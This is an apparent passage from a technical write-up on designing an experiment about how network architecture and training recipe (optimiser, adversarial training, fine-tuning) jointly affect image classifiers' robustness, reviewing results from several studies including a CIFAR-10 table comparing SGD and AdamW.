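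Each new seed should change as many sources of variation as possible, so in this experiment it would set the starting weights, the order of the images, the augmentation and the choice of held-out images. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the choice of data, starting weights and tuned settings all affect results markedly, and they recommend varying these sources together. A sensible first step is to run five seeds in two very different cells and calculate σ from those before running the rest.

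### Parts of the experiment that exist

In the closest recent study, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained five newer networks with each of three optimisers on CIFAR-10. The table gives the networks' accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks after training against the same kind of attack, for two of the optimisers.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Cost of AdamW |
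|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 6.2 points |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 1.6 points |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | −1.5 points |
| ViT-B | 31.0% | 12.1% | 18.9 points |
| ViT-L | 34.3% | 12.9% | 21.4 points |

AdamW ruined the transformers and hardly affected the WideResNets, but this apparent strong interaction probably came from the settings and not from an incompatibility between transformers and AdamW. With AdamW, the ViT-B classified only 18% of clean images correctly, where guessing gives 10%, so its training had largely failed. Liu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the same dataset with AdamW and reached 38% accuracy under AutoAttack.

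The results also depend on when training stops. Yan and colleagues' table uses the weights that scored best under attack on a small validation set, a choice they acknowledge may introduce bias. With the final weights, the smaller WideResNet does 4 points better when trained with AdamW than with SGD.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes a much larger experiment that combined 40 pretrained networks with two forms of adversarial training and three ways of fine-tuning, on six datasets. The researchers tuned each of the 1,440 combinations separately, which is a good model for fair tuning, although slower networks got fewer trials because the limit was on computing time. The effect of the training recipe depended on the architecture. Convolutional networks did better with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean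 and attacked images, while transformers did about equally well with either form. The networks included EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, but not AlexNet or VGG, and none was fine-tuned without adversarial training.

An older and smaller study that varied both architecture and training did include AlexNet. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. It found that adversarial training made the networks' filters respond to smoother patterns, which blocks high-frequency noise. It aimed to explain what robust networks learn, so it did not compare different recipes for ordinary training.

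Existing studies cover some rows of the design well for ordinary training. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) collects 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained. Hesse and colleagues attacked 19 architectures with and without the longest recipe from *ResNet strikes back*, but Wightman and colleagues had not trained AlexNet or VGG with that recipe.

The robustness of AlexNet on ImageNet therefore appears to be known only for weights trained with something close to the 2012 recipe and for adversarially trained weights. There seem to be no results for AlexNet trained with Adam, with a current recipe, or with pretraining and fine-tuning, and none for EfficientNet or ConvNeXt trained with the 2012 recipe. If a group could add only two of these combinations, the most useful would be AlexNet with Adam and EfficientNet with the 2012 recipe. Together with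 matching runs of AlexNet with the 2012 recipe and EfficientNet with Adam, they would complete a real version of the invented two-by-two table.
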